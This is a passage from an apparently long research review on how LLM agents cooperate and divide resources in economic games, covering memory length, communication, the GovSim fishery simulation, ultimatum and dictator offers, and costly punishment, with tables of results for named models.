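Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked about equally well whether agents saw two, three or four past rounds. This doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' later study, because Tewolde and colleagues varied memory only in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of Liu and colleagues' seven models cooperated almost every time at all memory lengths from 1 to 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell most sharply between three visible rounds (85%) and five (36%), mostly outside the range that Tewolde and colleagues covered. Their games were also short. Each round had a 70–90% chance of being followed by another, so games averaged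 about three to ten rounds, which left little time for a long record of defections to build up. We therefore can't assume that their result holds for agents that keep a full log for months.

The cause is probably the content of the history rather than its length. A defection and the retaliation it provokes stay visible to the agents until they fall outside the window. With a window of two rounds, this happens quickly and the agents can start again. Liu and colleagues checked this in the trust game by keeping 80 rounds of history but replacing all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

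They also argue that written reasoning makes the problem worse, but the evidence is mixed. With 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in the trust game when it answered without reasoning, compared with 7% of the time when it reasoned first. But Gemma-3-12B without reasoning free-rode in the public goods game at almost every history length. GPT-OSS-20B also did worse with a long history when it did not reason. Its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 195 to 117, on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 200 and mutual defection 100.

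In a further test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the trained model cooperated at least 95% of the time in all four games. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Play between copies of a cooperative model also cannot show whether it would stop cooperating with a partner that kept defecting, as a reciprocating agent would.

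Summaries of past play can do similar damage. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, groups of four models played a ten-round public goods game in which they could pay to punish each other. Some groups first played a series of shorter games. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson that was added to the agents' later prompts. These groups earned 153.6 tokens per agent, compared with 211.7 for groups that played no earlier games. The series began with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting makes sense, and one agent cited them as a reason to defect from the start of the longer game.

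When the experimenters replaced the lessons with generic advice, earnings rose to 251.1. But the paper lists a cooperation rate of 0% in both cases, so it is unclear whether the agents contributed more or just punished less.

### Adding a rival team

Efferson and colleagues argued in 2024 that repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain human cooperation only when they occur together, an effect they called super-additive cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025) looked for this effect in three small open-weight models in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*.

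Six copies of a model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and either player could end a match early. The prompt listed the payoffs as 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other player. In the first condition, every agent played every other agent and aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the highest group score, and agents played only members of the other team. In the third, agents played both teammates and opponents, and aimed for high personal and group scores. Each condition ran five times per model.

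| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined condition. The exception was Cogito, which did worst on questions about the rules and the state of play.

This is weak evidence that rivalry helped. Two teammates add 6 points to their team's score if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, so the group goal removes the dilemma from these matches. Teammates played each other only in the combined condition, in 6 of the 15 matches, and Tonini and Galke attribute most of the increase to those matches.

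Agents in the combined condition also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when the prompt didn't identify the opponent. Phi4 cooperated 43% of the time in that round, compared with 29% in each of the other conditions. But each agent faced two teammates and three rivals, so an unknown opponent had a 40% chance of being a teammate. A better test would keep the group goal and the matches between teammates, and remove only the other team.

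### What talking achieves

Agents can also try to agree on a plan before they act. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and not binding. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested one-word messages in a four-player stag hunt, where players get the highest payoff if they all hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets less than one who hunts a hare. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone hunting hares are both equilibria, as in the weakest-link game described earlier.

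In groups of four different models, the share of choices for the stag rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same jump in a follow-up.

Talk works well here because an agent that expects the others to hunt the stag has no reason to break its word. In a public goods game it does, since it can promise to contribute and then keep its tokens. The same paper tested messages in the ten-round public goods game with punishment, using two multipliers:

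| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, agents contributed more after talking but ended up with almost a third less, so measuring only contributions would have made talking look successful. According to the paper, agents that signalled an intention to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

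The perfect result with the higher multiplier is weak evidence of how agents behave in social dilemmas. When four players share the pool equally and the multiplier is 4, an agent gets back exactly one token for each token it contributes. Agents lost nothing by contributing, so they only had to coordinate, much as in the stag hunt.

### GovSim: sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that combines repeated play with open conversation. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

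The best plan is for each of the five agents to catch 10 tons a month. This leaves 50 tons in the lake, which then double to the original 100, and gives each agent 120 tons over the twelve months of the simulation. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake stays empty and they catch nothing more. Two other scenarios, a pasture with sheep and a river that factories pollute, use the same arithmetic.

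Most models available at the time exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%) and GPT-4-turbo (40%). Poor foresight seems to have been a larger problem than greed. Models that did better on separate questions about how much the group could safely take also sustained the resource for longer.

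When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations between agents, overuse rose by 22% among the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of runs. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. But these agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, though, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

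The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody did that?" It increased average survival by four months. But instead of asking the agents this question, the prompt told them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. It gave that amount as a number, so the agents did not have to work out the limit themselves.

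Silverio et al. (2026), in the later replication *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed that the prompt helps but traced the gain mainly to its numerical instructions. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, another later replication, found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

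*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), a third replication, supports the same conclusion. In the fishery, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models lasted one or two months without the prompt and all twelve with it. GPT-4o lasted all twelve months either way, but its agents were too cautious without the prompt. With it, their average total catch rose from 71 tons to 116, close to the maximum of 120. Knowing the exact limit would explain this increase better than a moral appeal for restraint would.

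Curvo and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after four DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit, and the fish stock lasted the full year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the stock lasted the year in only one run in three. Agents in GovSim fish before they first talk, so persuasion can come too late to prevent a collapse.

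GovSim's original scores are now out of date. Silverio et al. found that small recent models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, can sustain the resource. Van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Reasoning often hurt in the Memory Curse experiments, but it may help in GovSim because the main difficulty there is working out how much fishing the lake can sustain.

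A newer version, in *Theory of Scene* (2026), removes both the conversations and the universalization prompt, so agents can coordinate only through past catches. In another, from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write and vote on their own rules, which can include penalties for large catches. When fish were plentiful, making their own rules raised the share of runs in which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed everyone. In those runs, agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted these rules down.

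### Recognising the same partner

Direct reciprocity works only if agents can tell that they have met before. Suppose another round follows with probability *p*, and the two agents recognise each other in it with probability *q*. If they don't, they start again as strangers. A defection then has consequences only if there is another round and the agents recognise each other in it, so the earlier condition becomes *p* × *q* ≥ ½. With an 80% chance of another round, agents must recognise each other at least 62.5% of the time.

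This assumes that recognition fails as often for cooperators as for defectors. If an agent can change its name whenever it likes, it can defect against a cooperative partner, return as a stranger and defect again. The threat of retaliation then doesn't deter it, no matter how likely another round is.

Communication can sometimes help agents cooperate even if they don't recognize each other. In a stag hunt, one word can be enough for strangers to coordinate, because keeping to the plan is in everyone's interest. But in GovSim, agents need to know who overfished last month to confront the right one.

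Agents that work together on one long task can usually meet the condition if the software gives each a stable name and a record of what the others did. Coding tools that run several agents in parallel could be set up this way. Agents that regularly trade for the same two companies could be too, if each can verify which company the other represents.

Agents can't draw on past encounters with each other if they meet only once in an open market or if their operators wipe their memory between encounters. Their situation resembles the zero-history condition in the Memory Curse experiments, where six of the seven models contributed at most 11% of the time in the public goods game.

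## Why AI agents divide things equally

Agents that cannot recognise each other cannot base a division on past conduct. They can still split a sum equally, because that requires knowing only the size of the sum and the number of parties. An equal split is therefore easy to agree on but hard to interpret. An agent that proposes half may care about fairness, expect the other side to refuse anything less, or just be giving the most obvious answer.

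### Four ways to divide the same resources

Suppose agents A and B share 12 hours of processor time and 12 search credits. A's owner paid for two-thirds of each, but B has twice as many people waiting for its results as A. An hour is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, while a credit is worth 1 point to A and 3 to B.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6 hours, 6 credits | 6 hours, 6 credits | 24 | 24 |
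| By contribution | 8 hours, 8 credits | 4 hours, 4 credits | 32 | 16 |
| By need | 4 hours, 4 credits | 8 hours, 8 credits | 16 | 32 |
| Nobody prefers the other's share | 12 hours | 12 credits | 36 | 36 |

Economists call a division envy-free if nobody prefers another party's share to their own. The division in the last row is envy-free because each agent values its own share at 36 points and the other's at 12. The equal split is also envy-free, but it gives each agent 12 fewer points. Dividing by contribution makes B prefer A's share, and dividing by need makes A prefer B's.

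A weaker standard is proportionality, which requires each of *n* parties to value its own share at no less than 1/*n* of the whole. Here the whole is worth 48 points to each agent, so each must get at least 24. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses both standards to compare language models' fairness judgements with people's.

Most experiments divide money, which makes these rules hard to tell apart. Everyone wants more money, so whoever has the smaller share prefers the larger one, and only an equal split is envy-free. The money is usually unearned, and neither player knows what the other needs. An agent that splits $10 evenly could therefore be following any of the four rules.

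### Half each without an enforcer

In the demand game, two parties each claim a share without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the total, each gets what it claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms describes two people who write down claims to a cake and hand them to a referee. In an experiment by Nydegger and Owen, everyone asked to divide a dollar split it evenly.

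Self-interest alone does not explain an equal split. If one player claims 60% and the other 40%, neither can gain by changing only its own claim, because a higher claim would push the total above 100% and leave it with nothing, and a lower claim would give it a smaller share. This holds for every pair of positive claims that add up to 100%, so the game has many equilibria.

Skyrms narrows these down by imagining a large population whose members meet at random. Each member always makes the same claim, and claims that earn more become more common. If everyone claims 60%, they all get nothing, so a newcomer who claims 30% does better. If everyone claims 30%, a newcomer who claims slightly more does better. This reasoning rules out every shared claim except 50% and 100%. A population that claims 100% is unstable, because members of a small group claiming 45% would sometimes meet each other and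 earn something.

Populations in which people make different claims are less tidy. Suppose players can claim one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Let *g* be the proportion of greedy players, who claim two-thirds, and *m* the proportion of modest players, who claim one-third. Their average payoffs are:

- One-third for a modest player, whose claim is compatible with every other claim.
- ½ × (1 − *g*) for a player who claims half, because this fails only against greedy players.
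- ⅔ × *m* for a greedy player, who gets something only from modest ones.

If everyone claims half, each gets one-half. A modest newcomer would get one-third and a greedy one nothing, so neither type can spread. But if a population starts out half greedy and half modest, both types get one-third on average, while a newcomer who claims half gets only one-quarter and dies out. This population is stuck with unequal shares, even though it wastes a third of what there is to divide.

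The outcome therefore depends on the starting mix. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) reports that about 62% of populations settled on fair division in simulations that began with random mixes. The rate rises when players are more likely than chance to meet others who make the same claim, because two players who claim half each get half, while two who claim more than half get nothing.

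AI agents can meet this condition easily. Two copies of a model that respond identically to the same prompt will always make the same claim, so half is the most each can claim and still receive anything.

AI agents also fit another of Skyrms's assumptions better than people do. In his model, successful strategies reproduce unchanged. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) objects that adding genetics to the model gives very different results, but this objection is weaker for AI agents because an operator can copy them exactly.

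### When unequal conventions last

Unequal divisions can also persist when players can tell their roles apart. If every buyer claims 60% and every seller claims 40%, a single seller who claims half gets nothing, because the buyer still claims 60%. No seller can bring about an equal split alone, even if all sellers would prefer one.

The economist H. Peyton Young modelled such conventions in 1993. Players in his model look at a sample of past bargains, choose the claim that would do best against them, and occasionally make mistakes. If the same players take both roles at different times, the population splits things equally most of the time in the long run. If two separate groups bargain with each other, the lasting division can favour the group that knows more about past bargains or is less averse to risk. AI agents that are always prompted to act as the buyer, or always as the seller, resemble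 the two separate groups.

LLM agents can form conventions without an enforcer, although the best-known experiment did not test how they divide things. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent saw only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations converged on a single name.

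Agreeing on a name did not require fairness, because any shared name gave all the agents the same payoff. In the study, populations could also favour particular names when individual agents had no such preference. If the same happened in a demand game with roles, a population could drift into a 60–40 convention that none of its members had favoured at the start.

### What aversion to inequality predicts

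Players in the demand game can arrive at half each while caring only about their own payoffs. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people also dislike inequality itself. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, apply the two-player version of their formula to an LLM. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility, or satisfaction, is

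*x* − α(*y* − *x*) if the player has less than the other, and

*x* − β(*x* − *y*) if the player has the same or more.

Here α measures how much a player dislikes being behind and β how much it dislikes being ahead.

Consider an ultimatum game in which the proposer offers a share *s* of the total, up to one-half, and keeps 1 − *s*. The gap between them is 1 − 2*s*. A responder who accepts gets a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), and one who rejects gets 0. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

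*s* ≥ α ÷ (1 + 2α).

| Responder's α | Smallest share it accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 44% |

The threshold gets closer to 50% as α grows but never reaches it, so this responder always accepts an equal split.

A dictator, who faces no veto, has a utility of (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*), which simplifies to (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*. If β is above one-half, utility rises as the dictator gives more, up to an equal split. If β is below one-half, the dictator gives nothing. An ultimatum proposer with a low β offers the smallest share it expects the responder to accept, but may offer half if it is unsure what that share is.

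Two further predictions help in testing LLMs. Giving the responder a veto can raise the proposer's offer but never lower it. Nobody with these preferences offers more than half, because the responder would accept half and a larger offer would leave the proposer with less than the responder.

Corazzini and colleagues give typical human values of 0.6–1.0 for α and 0.2–0.3 for β. With these values, a responder rejects offers below about 27–33% of the total, and a dictator gives nothing. Many people offer half in the ultimatum game, so either they fear rejection or their β is well above this range.

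For Gemma-7B, a small Google model, the researchers estimate an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. These values would mean that the model dislikes being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of the human pattern. But the α estimate does not fit the model's reported behaviour. It implies rejecting any offer below about 24% of the pool, yet Corazzini and colleagues found that the model accepted any positive offer from pools of up to 10 units. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 requires an α of at most 0.125. The β estimate is also uncertain because it comes from ultimatum offers, which may partly reflect fear of rejection.

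### What people and models offer

In ultimatum experiments, people offer slightly more than 40% on average and most often exactly half, according to meta-analyses summarised in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Responders often reject offers below 20%.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues with 916 participants in northeast India. The largest sum, 20,000 rupees, equalled about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers.

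Araujo and Uhlig gave six models sums from $10 to $10,000 to divide. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI model. The researchers explained the rules and asked how much to propose and why, without assigning a personality or a goal. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the lowest share a responder should accept.

| Proposer | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Change in offer when the responder is a person |
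|---|---|---|---|
| People | just over 40% | often reject below 20% | not applicable |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | +7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | −24 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 16% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | no clear change |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | +7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | +13 points |

Llama 3.3's average offer looks the most human, but only because it averages very different offers. When splitting $10 with another AI, it offered about 92% if it was playing for itself and about 20% if it was advising a person. Its offers depended far more on whose money was at stake than on who the other player was.

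Four of the six models offered more to people than to AI models, which Araujo and Uhlig describe as the general pattern. Gemma did the opposite. None of the six was a leading model even when the study appeared, and the two smallest were the most generous on average.

DeepSeek and Gemma also offered another AI a smaller share when the sum was larger. The researchers' fitted estimates put their offers at about half of $10 but only about 5% of $10,000, whereas a rule of equal division would give half of either sum. When DeepSeek advised a person facing another person, its estimated offer stayed close to half, at about 49% of $10 and 46% of $10,000.

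### Why offer more than half?

Inequality aversion cannot explain average offers of 62% and 68%. In their written reasons, the models often treated rejection as the main danger and recommended offering more to avoid it. One Mistral response advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig conclude in their revised abstract that such apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

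If this is the reason, the models judge the risk badly. Llama 3.3 would accept about 10% on average, yet it offered another AI around nine times as much. Araujo and Uhlig estimated the most a proposer could keep, assuming an AI responder has the same acceptance threshold as the proposer. When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96% of that amount.

The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful makes them too generous, but their experiment did not test this. Models can also lose money by offering too little, as GPT-5 mini often did when playing for itself against people. It gave up about 60% of the available payoff as a result, assuming people reject any offer below 25%.

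The written reasons may also be misleading. In some, the model described the game as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players worse off, or recommended tit-for-tat in a game with only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a stated rationale does not prove that the model reached its offer that way.

### Removing the veto

A better test of fear of rejection is to remove the responder's veto and see whether the offer falls. Polachek and colleagues did this with ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. They used the instructions from the Indian experiment, which were worded to encourage low offers, and asked each model 150 times in every condition.

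Five models generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, as people do. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost nothing as the dictator. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and its reasoning covered how little it could offer without risking rejection.

The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the recipient had no veto. Neither fear of rejection nor inequality aversion predicts this. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games. The models may also have been responding to wording. A sentence telling them to behave like humans raised the ultimatum offers of seven of the ten, even though most already offered more than human players did.

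A dictator game can also separate fairness from the habit of giving half. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) multiplied the dictator's gift. Suppose a dictator has 10 tokens and the recipient gets three for each one given. A dictator who wants equal payoffs gives 2.5 tokens, which leaves both players with 7.5. A dictator who always gives half keeps 5, and the recipient ends up with 15. An altruist has reason to give more as the multiplier rises, because each token then does more good.

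Dodivers and Rafai found that the best explanation for ChatGPT-3.5's donations was that half is a focal point, meaning an answer that stands out as obvious. GPT-4o's choices fitted altruism better than inequality aversion. An equal split can therefore have different causes in two models from the same company.

### Responders that rarely refuse

Equal offers make strategic sense only if responders reject unequal ones, but LLM responders often accept them. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues, 2025) compares about 400,000 ultimatum game decisions collected from 17 open models with data from 4,166 people. Prompts gave the models personalities ranging from unselfish to very selfish.

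When the models acted as proposers, their share of fair offers fell from 91% with the least selfish personality to 17% with the most selfish, a steeper drop than among people. As responders, they kept accepting 75–92% of offers, whereas people with more selfish personalities rejected more.

In Araujo and Uhlig's study, most models set low thresholds for accepting an offer, although Mistral and the smaller Llama often demanded a large share. A proposer that learns the other model will accept less than half has little reason to offer half, unless a third party punishes unfair splits.

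Agents that refuse unfair offers could help spread fair ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) simulates ultimatum games in populations of people and AI agents. It took fewer agents to sustain fairness when they enforced it strategically than when they behaved fairly whatever others did. In this model, however, the designers choose the agents' strategies, so the results do not show that a language model would adopt them.

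### Equal splits when needs are hidden

The clearest case for treating equal splits as a shortcut comes from a negotiation game in which equal amounts are often a poor solution. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that required different combinations of resources and earned different rewards. In each of four rounds, each agent could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of a resource than there was, both got nothing.

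The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone with full information. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, in all possible pairings.

In 12.5% of rounds, both agents requested the same quantity of a shared resource. Almost half of these rounds (48.8%) fell short of the best joint result, and Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness". But about 48% of all rounds also fell short, based on an average of the success rates they report for each pairing and level of conflict. Rounds with equal splits did about as well as the rest, so we can't conclude from these numbers alone that splitting equally did any harm.

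The stronger evidence comes from a test in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start. Among pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen, equal splits with a poor joint result fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. If the agents had been committed to equal quantities, seeing the projects should have made little difference. It seems more likely that they split equally when they did not know what the other needed. An equal split is safe because two halves never exceed the supply, though the agents could have asked about each other's needs in their messages.

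Giving up the shortcut did not lead the agents to better plans. They reached the best joint result in 52.9% of rounds before the change and 50.0% after. They also became more likely to repeat an early plan even when it was not the best one.

The agents also made little use of turn-taking, another way for two partners to be fair when the best joint plan favours one side. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher reward switched from one partner to the other between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and partners alternated throughout in only 2.2% of games. Yet the agents appealed to fairness in 17.4% of all rounds.

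### A fair share with nothing to protect

An agent that chooses an equal share can also look cooperative when it is not responding to the situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a collective-risk game, designed to study group decisions about limiting climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it does not, they face a known risk of losing it all in a catastrophe.

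An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. Whether it is worth paying depends on the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe if the target is missed | Expected payoff if everyone pays 20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 |

Huynh and colleagues had six copies of a model play together at eleven levels of risk. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every level above zero. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

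Strong risk aversion could explain why the models paid at low risk, but it cannot explain paying at zero risk, when contributions cost the giver and help nobody. Four of the five models paid anyway, and only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped. The researchers then added an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions in units per player:

| Model | Zero risk, no stated goal | Zero risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
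|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given a clear goal, most models stopped contributing when there was no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk and an equal share at 90%. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each risk level, but when they played, they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

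The original prompt could have encouraged these contributions, because it said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Neutral wording made little difference to most models. Without the hints, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near 20 units, but Qwen's contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 (averaged over 10% and 90% risk). Qwen's nearly equal share under the original prompt therefore came partly from the wording, while Gemini could work out the same figure from the target.

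Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five players that followed fixed rules. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be an equal share. When the five partners always contributed the maximum, Grok contributed an average of 16.2 more units per game after the group was certain to reach the target. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt did not show the running total.

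A fixed equal share is a good rule when the risk is high and everyone follows it, but it leaves no surplus to make up for an agent that contributes less. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Groups made up only of Gemini agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

### When an equal split is impossible

Many things agents may have to allocate do not come in equal pieces. Han and colleagues compared how models and 150 people judge such cases. In each scenario, four parties divided ten items, and the participant learned which items it had received, then said whether that share was acceptable or whether it would like to swap. The study tested judgements of existing allocations, so the results do not show how models themselves would divide the items.

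People and models both preferred envy-free allocations, but most models were much less willing to accept allocations that met only weaker standards of fairness. People accepted such allocations about half the time, while advanced reasoning models almost never did. One of the weaker standards allows envy as long as removing a single item from the other party's share would end it.

The models were strict but not generous. They made more than 80% of the available swaps that would leave both parties at least as well off, while people made under half. A substantial minority of people made swaps that helped another party at their own expense, but most models never did.

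The standard the models applied also changed with the question they were asked. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When these models saw only their own items and were asked whether their share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they saw every share and could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation was already envy-free.

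The audit did not cover need or contribution, and its human participants came mainly from the United States and Canada. Its findings still matter for agents that negotiate for people, because indivisible items often have no exactly fair division. An agent that insists on an exactly fair division may reject a deal that the person it represents would have accepted.

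## Punishment of free-riders and of unfair division

A responder who rejects an unfair offer gives up its own share to deny the proposer the rest. Members of a public goods game can't do this, because a free-rider collects its share of the pool whatever they do. Experimenters can give them a similar power by adding a second stage to each round. In this stage, members see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings, which economists call costly punishment.

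### Who pays for punishment

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6, so each token contributed pays 0.4 to every member. A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. Suppose also that each token spent on punishment removes three from its target, a common rate in these experiments. If three players contribute everything and one of them then spends 5 tokens on punishing the fourth, the round ends like this:

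| | Before punishment | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 44 | 29 |
| Member who punishes | 24 | 19 |
| Each of the other two | 24 | 24 |

The free-rider would have had 32 by contributing, so it now has a reason to contribute next time. If it does, the other three each earn 32 in the next round instead of 24. This gain of 8 covers the 5 tokens the punisher spent and leaves it 3 ahead, while the other two gain the full 8 without paying anything. Each of the three would therefore rather let someone else do the punishing, and if they all wait, free-riding becomes profitable again.

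Members can free-ride on punishment just as they can on contributions to the pool, because punishment benefits the whole group but only the punisher spends tokens on it. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. The group could also punish members who fail to punish, but someone would have to spend tokens on that too. In the last round the punisher gets nothing back, so a threat to punish is not credible from players who care only about their own tokens.

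The problem is smaller when free-riders are rare. If everyone contributes, nobody has to punish, so a member who is willing to punish earns as much as one who is not. A group that relies on rewards has to keep giving them even when everyone contributes.

Some arrangements avoid the problem by taking enforcement away from ordinary members. In CoopEval, software collected the payments that contracts required, at no cost to the players. Seyedin and colleagues gave a manager the power to punish.

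### What people do

In practice, people often pay to punish. In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that contributions decline over the rounds when nobody can punish but stay high when people can. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the average human contribution in the final round at 3.0 of 20 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it, citing Fehr and Gächter and a later study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.

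People will also choose such a system. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants decide in every round whether to join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that allowed neither. Participants increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, even if they had first preferred the other. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, 92.9% were in the sanctioning group by the final rounds. The average contribution was 18.3 of 20 tokens, and there were 1.66 punishments for every reward.

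Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some societies punish high contributors as well as free-riders. Teo describes the punishment of high contributors as retaliation by free-riders against the cooperators who punished them.

### Seven agents choose between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted the design by Gürerk and colleagues for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, each with three steps:

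1. Each agent joins either a group that allows sanctions or one that does not.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.
3. Members of the sanctioning group can spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. Each token either adds 1 to another member's payoff as a reward or removes 3 as a punishment.

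The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. Agents saw their own last five rounds and a record of what everyone had done, but the software reshuffled the other agents' labels every round. An agent could see that someone had contributed nothing in round four, but not which of its current partners had done so, so no agent could build a reputation or punish a particular partner for what it had done in earlier rounds.

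Punishment could still work because it reached the free-rider within the same round and the free-rider remembered the loss. Such sanctions may therefore suit agents whose names change often. They are less promising for agents that lose their memory between rounds, which cannot learn from being punished and would respond only to a rule or threat in their current prompt.

The table shows averages over all rounds, except that the human figure for joining the sanctioning group comes from the final rounds:

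| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
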